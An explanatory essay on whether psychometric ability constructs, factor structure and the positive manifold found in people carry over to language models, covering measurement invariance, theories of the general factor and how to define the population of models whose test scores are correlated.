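# Do human ability constructs and their correlations carry over to language models?

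## Ability constructs and what it would take for them to carry over

Psychologists describe human ability with constructs, such as working memory or reasoning ability. Researchers can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from performance on several tests. Research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now uses the same terms, although these models' abilities come from training on text and not from growth, biology and schooling. In people, abilities are correlated in known ways, so a person's level of one ability helps predict their level of others. Researchers need separate evidence to know whether those correlations hold for language models.

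A reader who sees a language model score high on a reasoning test might conclude that it must also have good working memory, the ability to hold a small amount of information in use while processing it. This would be a sensible guess about a person. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews decades of studies that gave the same people both kinds of test. One analysis pooled 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that someone one standard deviation above average in reasoning will, on average, be about half a standard deviation above average in working memory. Studies that correct for measurement error find higher correlations, from 0.59 to about 0.90.

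Those figures describe people and can't simply be applied to a language model, which might reason well and still lose track of what it read a moment ago. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that readers still assume the human pattern holds for models, because they understand "reasoning" as they would if the word described a colleague. Freiesleben also cites studies that suggest such a mismatch between abilities, with very high scores on reasoning and very low scores on working memory.

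### Constructs, correlations and the general factor

The standard account of constructs comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which calls a construct "some postulated attribute of people". On this account, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to observable behaviour and to other constructs. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of laws the nomological network. They illustrated it with an invented test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, the correlations together favour anxiety, although none of them would settle the question alone.

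A correlation between test scores describes a group of test-takers. One person can have a reasoning score and a memory score, but calculating the correlation between them requires scores from many people. For language models, it likewise requires scores from many models, and the result depends a good deal on which models the researcher includes.

People who do well on one ability test tend to do well on others, so scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 Ecuadorian adults took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs of tests correlated positively. The pattern is less consistent for single questions. As *g versus c* notes, low, zero and even negative correlations are common among the items of intelligence tests, so a single negative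 correlation between items does not refute the manifold.

Factor analysis condenses such a table of correlations into a few underlying dimensions, or factors. In its simplest form it uses one factor for all the tests:

score = loading × factor + error

The factor loading is the strength of the relation between a test and the factor. "Error" covers everything else that moves the score, from luck to skills that only this test needs. To see what the equation implies, put the factor and all scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The correlation of two tests is then the average, across test-takers, of the product of their two scores:

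$$(\lambda_1 F + e_1)(\lambda_2 F + e_2)$$

Here $F$ is the factor, the $\lambda$s are the loadings and the $e$s are the errors. Every term that contains an error averages to zero, and the average of $F^2$ is 1, which leaves $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Real data sometimes fit this very well. In the data on children's school performance used by Charles Spearman, the English psychologist who proposed a general factor in 1904, classics and music had loadings of 0.958 and 0.646. The product of these loadings is 0.62, and the observed correlation was 0.63. Other pairs of tests fit badly. In a Scottish sample that took a Wechsler intelligence test, a block-pattern puzzle and an object-assembly puzzle had loadings of 0.70 and 0.56 on the general factor, which predicts a correlation of 0.39, but the observed correlation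 was 0.58. The two puzzles evidently share something beyond what all the tests share, presumably visual skill. Psychologists add factors between the general factor and the individual tests to account for surpluses like this one.

The general factor, which psychologists write as *g*, is the single dimension that accounts for most of what the tests in a set have in common. It appears well beyond the Western populations in which psychologists first studied it. Fradera's *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that "general intelligence" is a human universal* (2018) describes a reanalysis by Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham of data from about 50,000 people in 31 non-Western countries. On average, the first factor accounted for almost half of the variation in scores. By the final count, reported in Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, 94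 of the 97 datasets had a general factor. Fradera cautions that the general factor need not be the same one in every dataset, and this caution applies with more force to language models.

The usual model of human abilities is Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* summarises it as a hierarchy with general ability at the top, about eight broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow skills at the base. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving new problems that can't be solved from learned knowledge alone), acquired knowledge (what a person has learned and can recall or apply), working memory, visual processing and processing speed. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, is not one of the broad abilities.

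CHC is less of a unified theory than its name implies. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recounts how a test developer negotiated the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, which later annoyed both John Horn and John Carroll. Carroll put a general factor at the top of the hierarchy, while Horn considered it a statistical abstraction and left it out. So anyone who asks whether language models fit CHC has to say whose version they mean, at least for the top of the hierarchy.

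### Evidence that a test measures one ability and not another

Psychologists look for two kinds of evidence that a test measures its intended construct. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted on discriminant evidence because a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests meant to measure something else.

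Their best example is an old test of social intelligence. Its parts on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each part correlated more highly with the matching part of an ordinary test of mental alertness, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The data gave no reason to think that the social test measured a separate ability.

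Tests of different abilities should correlate less than tests of the same ability, but their correlation can still be well above zero. Suppose that one reasoning test has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning and a second has a loading of 0.7. They should correlate at 0.56. If we replace the second with a working memory test that has a loading of 0.7 on working memory, and the two constructs correlate at 0.72, a pooled estimate that Hagemann and colleagues report for people, the expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.72 × 0.7, or about 0.40. That would still be good discriminant evidence, because 0.40 is lower than 0.56.

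Freiesleben sets a different standard, that reasoning scores should not correlate at all with a distinct ability such as social intelligence. This seems too strict for abilities. If they form a positive manifold, in which every ability correlates somewhat with every other, a researcher who demands zero correlation will reject sound tests. Campbell and Fiske required only that measures of the same construct agree more than measures of different constructs.

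### Five things that carrying over can mean

The claim that a human construct carries over to language models can mean at least five things, and it can be true of a construct in one sense but not in another.

The weakest claim is that researchers can give the test to a language model and score the answers, but even this can go wrong. If a published test was in the training text, a high score may reflect recall of the answers. A score that looks sound may also mean little. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports results from three language models that answered a standard questionnaire on five personality traits. Some scales had good internal consistency, meaning that their items agreed with one another, which is a common sign of a reliable test. Yet the answers lacked the five-trait structure found in human answers, and the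 models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955 that high internal consistency may even lower validity.

A stronger claim is that the same tests group together in models as in people. If four tests form a reasoning factor among people and three others form a memory factor, the same four and the same three should do so among models. Questionnaire items have often failed to group this way. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites work in which items grouped by whether agreement raised or lowered the score, rather than by the trait they were supposed to measure.

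Stronger again is the claim that the tests work in the same way in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance: the test relates to its construct identically in the two groups, so that researchers can compare their scores. To state it exactly, the factor equation needs one more term:

score = intercept + loading × factor + error

The intercept is the score that a test-taker of average ability can expect, so it reflects how easy the test is. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.8 among both people and models, but its intercept is half a standard deviation lower for models, perhaps because the layout of the questions causes them to make errors. A model will then score, on average, half a standard deviation below a person of equal ability, and it would be wrong to read that gap as a difference in ability. The same fault in a single question is called differential item functioning,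 which means that the question is harder for members of one group than for members of the other with the same overall ability.

Invariance has levels, and each level adds a requirement to the one before. The lowest level, claimed in the previous step, requires that tests form the same groups in humans and in language models.

| Level | What must match between the groups | What researchers can then compare |
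|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the tests that belong to each | The broad structure of ability |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Correlations between factors |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of ability |
| Residual | The amount of error in each test as well | Scores with equal error (not necessary for comparing averages) |

To test for invariance, a researcher fits one factor model to both groups at once, then forces the loadings to be equal and checks whether this noticeably worsens the fit. If it doesn't, the researcher does the same with the intercepts, and then with the error variances. In *Position* (2025), a paper against using human tests on AI systems, Sühr and colleagues argue that without this check nobody can read a model's score as equivalent to a person's. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*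 requires scalar invariance (equal loadings and intercepts), or its counterpart for rating-scale answers, for comparing averages.

Full measurement invariance is hard to achieve even among people. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* (Rodríguez-Cancino and Concha-Salgado, 2023) tested a Wechsler intelligence test for children, which draws on CHC theory, on 740 Chilean children aged 6 to 16. Every level of invariance held between boys and girls. Between age groups, the ten subtests still sorted into the same five abilities, but the loadings matched only in part and the intercepts did not match. The loadings differed most in the two fluid reasoning subtests. If a leading intelligence test does not measure reasoning in quite the same way in a seven-year-old and a fifteen-year-old from one country, then a failure of scalar invariance between people and language models would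 not prove that the models have an alien kind of mind, though it would rule out comparing averages directly.

The next claim is that the construct keeps its relations to other constructs. The reader in the opening case relies on this claim, but measurement invariance does not guarantee it. Even if the reasoning and working memory tests had the same loadings, intercepts and errors among models as among people, the two *factors* could correlate at 0.72 among people and at 0.10 among models. If the reasoning test had a loading of 0.8 and the memory test a loading of 0.7, their scores would then correlate at about 0.40 among people and 0.06 among models. Each test would still measure its construct faithfully, but a model's reasoning score would be nearly useless for inferring its working memory.

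The opposite combination is also possible, because comparing correlations between factors requires matching loadings but not matching difficulties. The questions that are hard for models could be quite different from those that are hard for humans, and the factors could still correlate as they do in humans. The five claims run from modest to ambitious, but a more ambitious claim does not always imply the more modest ones.

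When an expected relation between two tests fails to appear, the cause is also hard to identify. Cronbach and Meehl noted that either test may be at fault, or the idea of the construct itself. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since the design of tests for language models is still immature. That is reasonable for now, but it becomes less so each time a better test gives the same result.

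The most ambitious claim is that the same cause produces the relations in people and in language models. Freiesleben connects this standard with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, for whom a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too much to demand of language models and would define their capabilities by their relations instead. For the general factor, the standard is hard to meet even in people. McGrew distinguishes the *g* found by factor analysis from the still unknown brain mechanisms that produce it, and quotes Carroll's admission that the factor might be a mathematical artefact. Until the human cause is identified, researchers can hardly show that a language model shares it.

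Researchers can, however, sometimes trace correlations between models' test scores to a cause that has no human counterpart. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, which alone can make their scores on different tests rise together. Reasoning and working memory could therefore correlate across all models much as they do in people, even if better reasoners were no more likely to have better memory among models of the same size.

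## Why abilities go together in people, and whether the reasons apply to trained networks

Psychologists agree that human abilities correlate positively, but after more than a century they still disagree about why. Finding a general factor doesn't explain the correlations, because one appears in any set of positive correlations, whatever caused them. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by a statistician who doubts that the factor is a real cause, illustrates this with a thousand randomly generated sets of positive correlations among five imaginary tests. On average, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variation in scores. *Genetics and intelligence differences* (Plomin and Deary, 2014) puts the figure at about 40% for varied sets of real tests.

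An explanation therefore has to account for the correlations themselves. Psychologists have variously proposed that all abilities share a cause, that different tests draw on some of the same mental elements, and that abilities help one another develop. Each may have a counterpart in a language model, a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a developer trains to predict text.

### A single common cause

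The idea of a common cause goes back to Spearman's *General Intelligence* (1904). Spearman tested how finely 24 village schoolchildren could distinguish pitches, shades of light and weights, and collected three gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a grading were positive, and they averaged 0.38.

Spearman then corrected for measurement error. The gradings correlated with one another at only 0.55 on average and the sensory tests at only 0.25, so both sets were noisy measures of whatever their members had in common. He divided 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1, and concluded that the gradings and the sensory tests shared the same common element. The method was rough. In a second school the same formula gave 1.04, which is impossible for a true correlation.

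His other argument used the pattern of correlations in that second school. Classics correlated with French, English, mathematics and pitch discrimination at 0.83, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.66, and music correlated with the same four at 0.57, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.40. If one factor is the only link between the tests, dividing the classics correlation by the music correlation cancels the other subject's loading, so each ratio should equal the ratio of the classics loading to the music loading, which is 1.48. The four ratios are 1.46, 1.53, 1.37 and 1.65, a fairly good fit for data from a few dozen boys.

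Spearman left open what the cause was and whether there was only one, since he wrote of "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He later called it mental energy. Other psychologists have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size or the efficiency of neurons, but van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that none of these has been generally accepted as the sole cause.

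### Many small elements that tests share

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without a common cause. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, he applied Spearman's formulas to totals from dice throws. Two totals that include some of the same dice will correlate, even though each die falls independently of the others.

Thomson later replaced the dice with "bonds", small unspecified elements of the mind. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds. People differ in the strength of each, and strength in one bond is unrelated to strength in any other. A test that draws on a random half of them adds up 500 strengths. Another test that independently draws on half will have about 250 bonds in common with it. If every bond has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500 and the two tests have a covariance of 250, so they correlate at 250/500 = 0.5. For tests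 that draw on shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $N$ bonds, the expected correlation is:

$$r = \frac{p_1 p_2 N}{\sqrt{p_1 N}\,\sqrt{p_2 N}} = \sqrt{p_1 p_2}$$

The correlation, √(p₁p₂), does not depend on the number of bonds. Shares of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, would give a correlation of 0.6. Since √(p₁p₂) equals √p₁ × √p₂, it has the form of a product of two loadings, so a factor analysis of such tests will find a general factor even though the model contains no general ability.

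*g, a Statistical Myth* describes a simulation of this kind, with 11 imaginary tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Each test drew on between 154 and 479 abilities from a shared pool of 500, plus others of its own. Only three abilities contributed to all 11 tests. A single factor still accounted for 48% of the variation among 1,000 simulated people, and a standard statistical check gave no reason to add another factor. Over a thousand repetitions of the simulation, the average was lower, at 29%.

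A single factor fits the simulated scores too well. Scores on real intelligence tests fail the same check, because groups of similar tests, such as the two visual puzzles in the Scottish data, correlate more strongly than a single factor predicts. Van der Maas and colleagues list three further objections from the psychologists Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although a narrow test should need few bonds. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and backwards, which look alike, correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared bonds should weaken many abilities at once.

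Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes the more basic objection that because Thomson assumes any bond can contribute to any test, each bond is already a piece of general ability, and Thomson has merely cut Spearman's factor into small parts. The assumption does matter, since verbal and spatial tests wouldn't correlate if each kind could draw only on its own separate bonds. But a pool of independent bonds still differs from a single cause, because a person who is strong in one bond is no more likely to be strong in another, and two people with the same total can have quite different strengths.

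Test scores alone may never settle the dispute between Thomson's and Spearman's accounts. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's theory in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A follow-up paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, described the two accounts as statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about how the brain works.

### Processes that act as a bottleneck

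Thomson never said what a bond was. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) sets out process overlap theory, which keeps the idea of overlap but names the overlapping parts. Many different tests require executive attention, a group of processes that includes keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Fewer tests require any particular verbal or spatial process. No single process contributes to every item, so on this theory there is no general ability, even though the tests all correlate.

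The theory also has a rule for combining the processes. The probability that a person answers an item correctly is:

$$P = \prod_{l=1}^{D} \frac{e^{s_l}}{1+e^{s_l}}, \qquad s_l = \sum_{m=1}^{C} a_l\,(\Theta_{lm} - b_l)$$

Solving the item requires $C$ processes in each of $D$ domains, such as executive and spatial. $\Theta_{lm}$ is the person's level on process $m$ in domain $l$, $b_l$ is the item's difficulty in that domain, and $a_l$ is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people there. Within a domain the terms add, so a strong spatial process can make up for a weak one. Across domains the probabilities multiply, which rules out such compensation. Someone who meets an item's spatial demands with probability 0.9 and its executive demands with probability 0.5 will solve it with probability 0.45, and perfect spatial ability would raise this only to 0.50.

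Weak executive attention therefore limits performance on many tests. This would explain why working memory and fluid reasoning are so closely related in people, since tests of both depend heavily on executive attention. Because other processes serve only verbal or only spatial tests, the theory also predicts the broad abilities in the middle of the CHC hierarchy, which Thomson's random sampling does not. The theory is weakest on the executive processes themselves, and Conway and colleagues concede that it has not specified what they are or how they relate to one another. If people who were strong in one of these processes tended to be strong in the others, the theory would be hard to tell apart from Spearman's.

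### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated during development because each helps the others grow. A child with better short-term memory can develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They called this mutualism and borrowed its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

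$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_{ij}\, x_j\, x_i}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the current level of ability $i$, and the left side is its rate of change. The first term on the right describes how the ability would grow alone. $a_i$ sets the rate of this growth, which speeds up at first and then slows as the ability approaches $K_i$, a limit that depends on resources such as the neural system behind that ability. The second term adds the growth due to all the other abilities. $M_{ij}$ is how strongly ability $j$ helps ability $i$ grow, and the size of the effect also depends on the current levels of both. The limits, growth rates and starting levels differ from person to person, but $M$ is the same for everyone.

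Growth stops when the right side equals zero. Dividing by $a_i x_i$ and rearranging gives the final level:

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\, x_j$$

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability. The main simulation had 16 abilities, with every $M_{ij}$ set at 0.05 and an average limit of 3. If every ability had the average limit, each would reach a level x, where x = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × x. This gives x = 12, four times what an ability would reach alone.

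The correlations follow from the same equation. Solving it for all 16 abilities together gives:

$$x_i = \frac{K_i + 0.2\,(K_1 + K_2 + \dots + K_{16})}{1.05}$$

Every ability now contains the sum of all the limits, so any two abilities correlate at about 0.51 even though the limits are unrelated. In the simulation the correlations were close to 0.5, and one factor fitted the scores of 1,000 simulated people. The result hardly differed from a simulation of a common cause, in which the limits correlated at 0.5 and the abilities did not help each other. When van der Maas and colleagues made the help stronger within groups of four abilities (0.08) than between groups (0.02), they got four group factors with a general factor above them, much as in real tests.

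Neither the growth rate nor the starting level appears in the final equation, so early scores should predict little about adult ability. This agrees with an often repeated finding from 1949 that test performance in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with performance at 18. The evidence is less favorable for another prediction, that the general factor should strengthen as children grow if help between abilities creates the correlations. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The factor strengthened slightly up to about age 10, but much or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. The theory could still hold if abilities helped each other mostly before the age of two and a half, but the examples its proponents give provide no reason to expect that.

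### Genes and schooling

Genetic studies find that abilities overlap more in their genetic influences than in test scores. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic influences affect two traits. Plomin and Deary report that different cognitive tests correlate at about 0.3 on average, while their genetic correlations are typically above 0.6. In a study of more than 5,000 pairs of 12-year-old twins, the genetic correlations of intelligence with reading, mathematics and language were 0.88, 0.86 and 0.91. Shared genetic influences explained about two-thirds of the ordinary correlations between these abilities. An analysis of DNA from unrelated children, which doesn't depend on the assumptions of twin studies, also found high genetic correlations, but with wide margins of error.

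These results make it hard to believe that separate sets of genes produce separate abilities, but they don't favour Spearman over his rivals. *g, a Statistical Myth* points out that if every one of Thomson's bonds is partly heritable, the apparent general factor will be heritable too, and tests that share bonds will share genetic influences. In the simplest version of this account, the genetic correlation would equal the ordinary one. To explain a genetic correlation of 0.6 and an ordinary one of 0.3, Thomson's supporters would have to add non-genetic influences, including measurement error, that affect only one test. Spearman's supporters can add these too. Plomin and Deary think the influence of the shared genes begins early in the causal chain, in brain structure and function, but they accept that the findings fit several accounts of how the brain produces abilities.

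Upbringing also contributes. *Generalist genes and the Internet generation*, a study of ten-year-old twins, found that influences shared by children in the same family accounted for about 40% of the correlation between abilities such as reading and mathematics. These influences include both home life and school, so the figure does not measure the effect of schooling alone.

Some indirect evidence from Spearman suggests that abilities correlate more when people have had much the same teaching, and less when they specialise. When he limited one comparison to the 22 boys who took music lessons, the corrected correlation between pitch discrimination and school performance rose from 0.69 to 0.78. He also noted that correlations between subjects were lower among students at Columbia University, and suggested that students there put their effort into the subjects that suited their plans.

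### Possible counterparts in networks

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models. Krakauer regards the general factor as closer to a real mechanism if models' scores correlate because the models share an architecture and a training task (predicting text). On this view, it is closer to a statistical summary if the scores correlate because the models learned from overlapping text, or because later models are better at everything. Krakauer adds that developers optimise models for known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks.

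The table lists these counterparts with others that are inferences from the human theories. The predictions are inferences throughout.

| Explanation in people | Possible counterpart in networks | Predicted correlations across models | Origin of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Parameter count | Positive between all tests on which size helps; much weaker among models of equal size | Inference from a relation that Burnell and colleagues measured |
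| Common cause | Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training | Positive between most tests; much weaker at equal compute | Inference |
| Common cause | Shared architecture and training task | None unless models differ in something else | Krakauer |
| Thomson's bonds | Skills that a network reuses across tasks | Higher for tests that need more of the same skills | Inference |
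| Process overlap | A requirement of nearly every benchmark, such as giving answers in the right format | Positive even between tests of unrelated abilities | Inference |
| Mutualism | Learning one skill makes another easier to learn | Rising in the course of training | Inference |
| Common schooling | A shared body of training text | Positive if models differ in how much they learn from it | Krakauer for the text; the link to schooling is an inference |
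| Coaching for tests | Post-training (adjusting a model after it has learned from text) aimed at many benchmarks | Higher among the targeted benchmarks than between them and others | Krakauer for the practice |
| Differences in age | Release date | Positive between all tests in a sample that spans several years | Krakauer for the trend; the link to age is an inference |
| Shared genes | None | None | None |

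Parameter count is the easiest of these to measure. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) studied 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023. The logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with predicting text. If size were the only link between comprehension and reasoning, the two should correlate at about 0.36 (0.70 × 0.51). The observed correlation was 0.51, but with so few models its margin of error ran from 0.19 to 0.73, so size could still be the only link.

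A factor of this kind needn't have anything to do with thought. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes a factor analysis of cars in which the leading factor rose with price, weight, engine size and number of passengers, and essentially measured the car's size.

Burnell and colleagues found almost no relation between the amount of training text and any of the three abilities. Where the amount was known, it ranged only from 180 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while model size varied almost two-hundredfold. Such a small range can't explain much of the difference in the models' scores, so the result isn't evidence that the amount of text is unimportant.

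For the same reason, if every model had the same architecture and learned equally well from the same text, the architecture and text would create no differences between models, and therefore no correlations. They could still determine which abilities are affected by other differences between models. For example, if the text mixes law, arithmetic and computer code, a model with the capacity to learn more from it will do better in all three subjects. The weights $M$ have a similar role in mutualism, where they are the same for everyone and produce correlations only because people's limits differ.

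A bottleneck such as answer format could easily produce a general factor. For example, half the models in a sample might always answer in the format that the scoring program expects, while the other half do so only half the time. The models' underlying skills on two benchmarks might each average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and be unrelated to each other and to format. If an answer counts only when it is both correct and correctly formatted, a model's expected score is its skill multiplied by its rate of correct formatting. Across the sample, the two benchmark scores would correlate at about 0.78.

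Mutualism would be easier to test in networks than in children, because developers can save copies of a network throughout its training and give each copy the same tests. They could also remove one kind of text from the training data and see whether other skills get worse. But training doesn't always help every ability. Among the 29 models, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions and answer questions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse text prediction (−0.50). The tuned models may have differed from the others in other ways, so this comparison can't show that tuning caused either effect. If tuning does improve reasoning and worsen text prediction, it would lower the correlation between the two abilities, as specialisation may do among university students.

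Genes have no counterpart in the table because nothing in a network corresponds to them closely enough. Developers copy models and build new ones from old ones, but this doesn't combine the inherited traits of two parents, and no biological growth turns those traits into abilities over a childhood. Family life has no counterpart either. If language models show a positive manifold, one can arise without any of these causes, even if they matter a great deal in people.

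Researchers can infer little about causes from positive correlations among abilities alone. In people, a correlation of 0.5 could come from a common cause, from two tests that each use half of Thomson's bonds, or from 16 abilities that help one another slightly. Among language models, it could also come from differences in size, release date or answer format. So even if models' abilities correlate as human abilities do, the cause may be different, and the correlations may not persist in a different set of models.

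## Who counts as an examinee when the test-takers are language models

The examinee population is the set of test-takers that a correlation describes. It is obvious who the examinees are in a study of people, but a researcher who studies language models has to decide whether two versions of a model are two examinees or one, and whether the same model counts again under different instructions. This choice matters because the same two abilities can be unrelated in one population and correlate at 0.9 in another.

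Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a "model instance" as a particular architecture with particular initial parameter values, trained on particular data. Changing any of the three creates a new instance. Trott adds that the definition could also include the prompt, which would make it even harder to say what population an instance comes from.

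### Seven kinds of test-taker

At least seven kinds of test-taker are possible, and describing them requires a few technical terms. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, called the base model, to a narrower purpose. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that a developer saves partway through training. A reasoning budget limits how much text a model may write while working out an answer. A persona is a character, such as a retired nurse, that the model is prompted to play.

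| Test-takers | What differs between them | Closest human design | What a correlation can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate releases | Developer, training text, size and date, all at once | A survey of people of all ages and backgrounds | Whether models that are good at one task tend to be good at another | Which of the differences is responsible |
| Fine-tuned copies of one base model | Only the later training | Identical twins who went to different schools | Whether further training tends to change two abilities together | How the abilities were related before the later training |
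| Sizes within a family | Mainly parameter count | Children of different ages in one family | Whether both abilities improve with size | Whether they are related among models of equal size |
| Training checkpoints | Amount of training | One child, tested every year | Whether two abilities develop at the same time | Whether finished models that are better at one are better at the other |
| One model under different prompts or reasoning budgets | Conditions of testing | One person, tested with more or less time | Whether the same conditions help both abilities | How the abilities are related across models |
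| Repeated samples from one model | Chance | One person, retested on the same day | How much scores vary by luck | How the abilities are related |
| Personas | The character in the prompt | One actor in many roles | Which abilities go together in the characters the model plays | Whether they go together in the model itself |

Separately released models most resemble the people in an ordinary intelligence study, but the test-taker isn't always a model alone. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on the tables of scores behind AI evaluation, points out that in tests of multi-step computer tasks, the test-taker is a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it search, use tools and recover from errors. The scores then partly reflect the scaffold, and a model tested with ten scaffolds takes up ten rows of the table.

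Correlations across sizes or checkpoints are often very high. If four sizes of a model score 30, 50, 65 and 75 on one test and 20, 45, 60 and 80 on another, the correlation is 0.99. Any two skills that improve steadily with size will give a similar figure, even if they are otherwise unrelated, just as height and vocabulary are correlated in growing children.

Trott examined small models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting values, and measured how strongly their components attended to the preceding word at 16 points in training. This behaviour usually appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and the number of steps alone accounted for 95% of the variation across all models and points in training. Copies that differ only in their starting values may therefore be too alike to be much use for studying individual differences, although Trott measured an internal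 behaviour, not test scores.

Treating repeated runs of one model as separate examinees can hide a correlation between abilities. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model that takes a test 100 times will get slightly different scores. Luck on a reasoning test is unrelated to luck on a separate memory test, so across the 100 runs the two scores should correlate at about zero, even if reasoning and memory are closely related across models.

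Combining runs from several models doesn't help much either, because ten models tested 100 times each are still only ten models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the recognition memory of six models and found that about half of the variation in recognition accuracy depended on which model was answering. The paper therefore treats its findings as specific to those six models, however many answers each gave.

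Personas are the least like separate examinees. A model playing a weak student may fail questions it could otherwise answer, so correlations between scores across personas reflect what the model has learned about such characters. Some studies with personality questionnaires nevertheless use personas as their sample.

### Pooling models from different generations

Separate releases often span several years, and this alone can create a correlation between test scores. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of models from two generations. Within each generation, reasoning and memory scores are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 5 points. The newer generation scores 30 points higher on average on both tests.

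Each generation's average is then 15 points from the overall average. This adds 15² = 225 to the variance of each test, on top of the 5² = 25 within generations, for a total of 250. The covariance comes entirely from the gap between generations and equals 15 × 15 = 225. The pooled correlation is therefore:

$$r = \frac{225}{250} = 0.9$$

A model's reasoning score would predict its memory score well, but only because it would indicate the model's generation. Even if the two scores had a correlation of −0.5 within each generation, their correlation across all the models would still be 0.85.

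Pooling six-year-olds with adults has the same effect. In such a sample, people with bigger feet would have much larger vocabularies. Psychologists avoid this by comparing each person's intelligence test score with the scores of people the same age. Average human performance drifts over the decades, but Kearns notes that the population of language models is much more volatile, which makes stable factors hard to find.

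Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.68 between those from different subjects. It similarly cautions that correlations will be higher for benchmarks with few scores spread over many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Someone choosing between an old model and a new one can still correctly infer from a pooled correlation that the new one will probably be better at both tasks. But someone choosing between two current models needs the correlation within a generation, which is why some studies adjust for release date and size.

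### Related models and the effective sample size

A sample of language models can also contain much less information than its size suggests. If 20 models come from the same base model, each one adds less than an unrelated model would. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of unrelated test-takers that would give an equally precise estimate. For a correlation it is about:

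$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models, $m$ is the number in each family, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations between the scores of models in the same family on the first and second tests, respectively.

The formula contains the product $\rho_x\rho_y$ because a correlation, on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is the average of $x_i y_i$, the product of each model's two scores. If the two abilities are truly uncorrelated and none of the models are related, these products vary independently and their average has variance $1/n$. For two related models, the products have a covariance of $\rho_x\rho_y$. Each model has $m-1$ relatives, so the variance of the average rises to $(1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y)/n$. If the abilities are correlated, the formula is only a rough guide.

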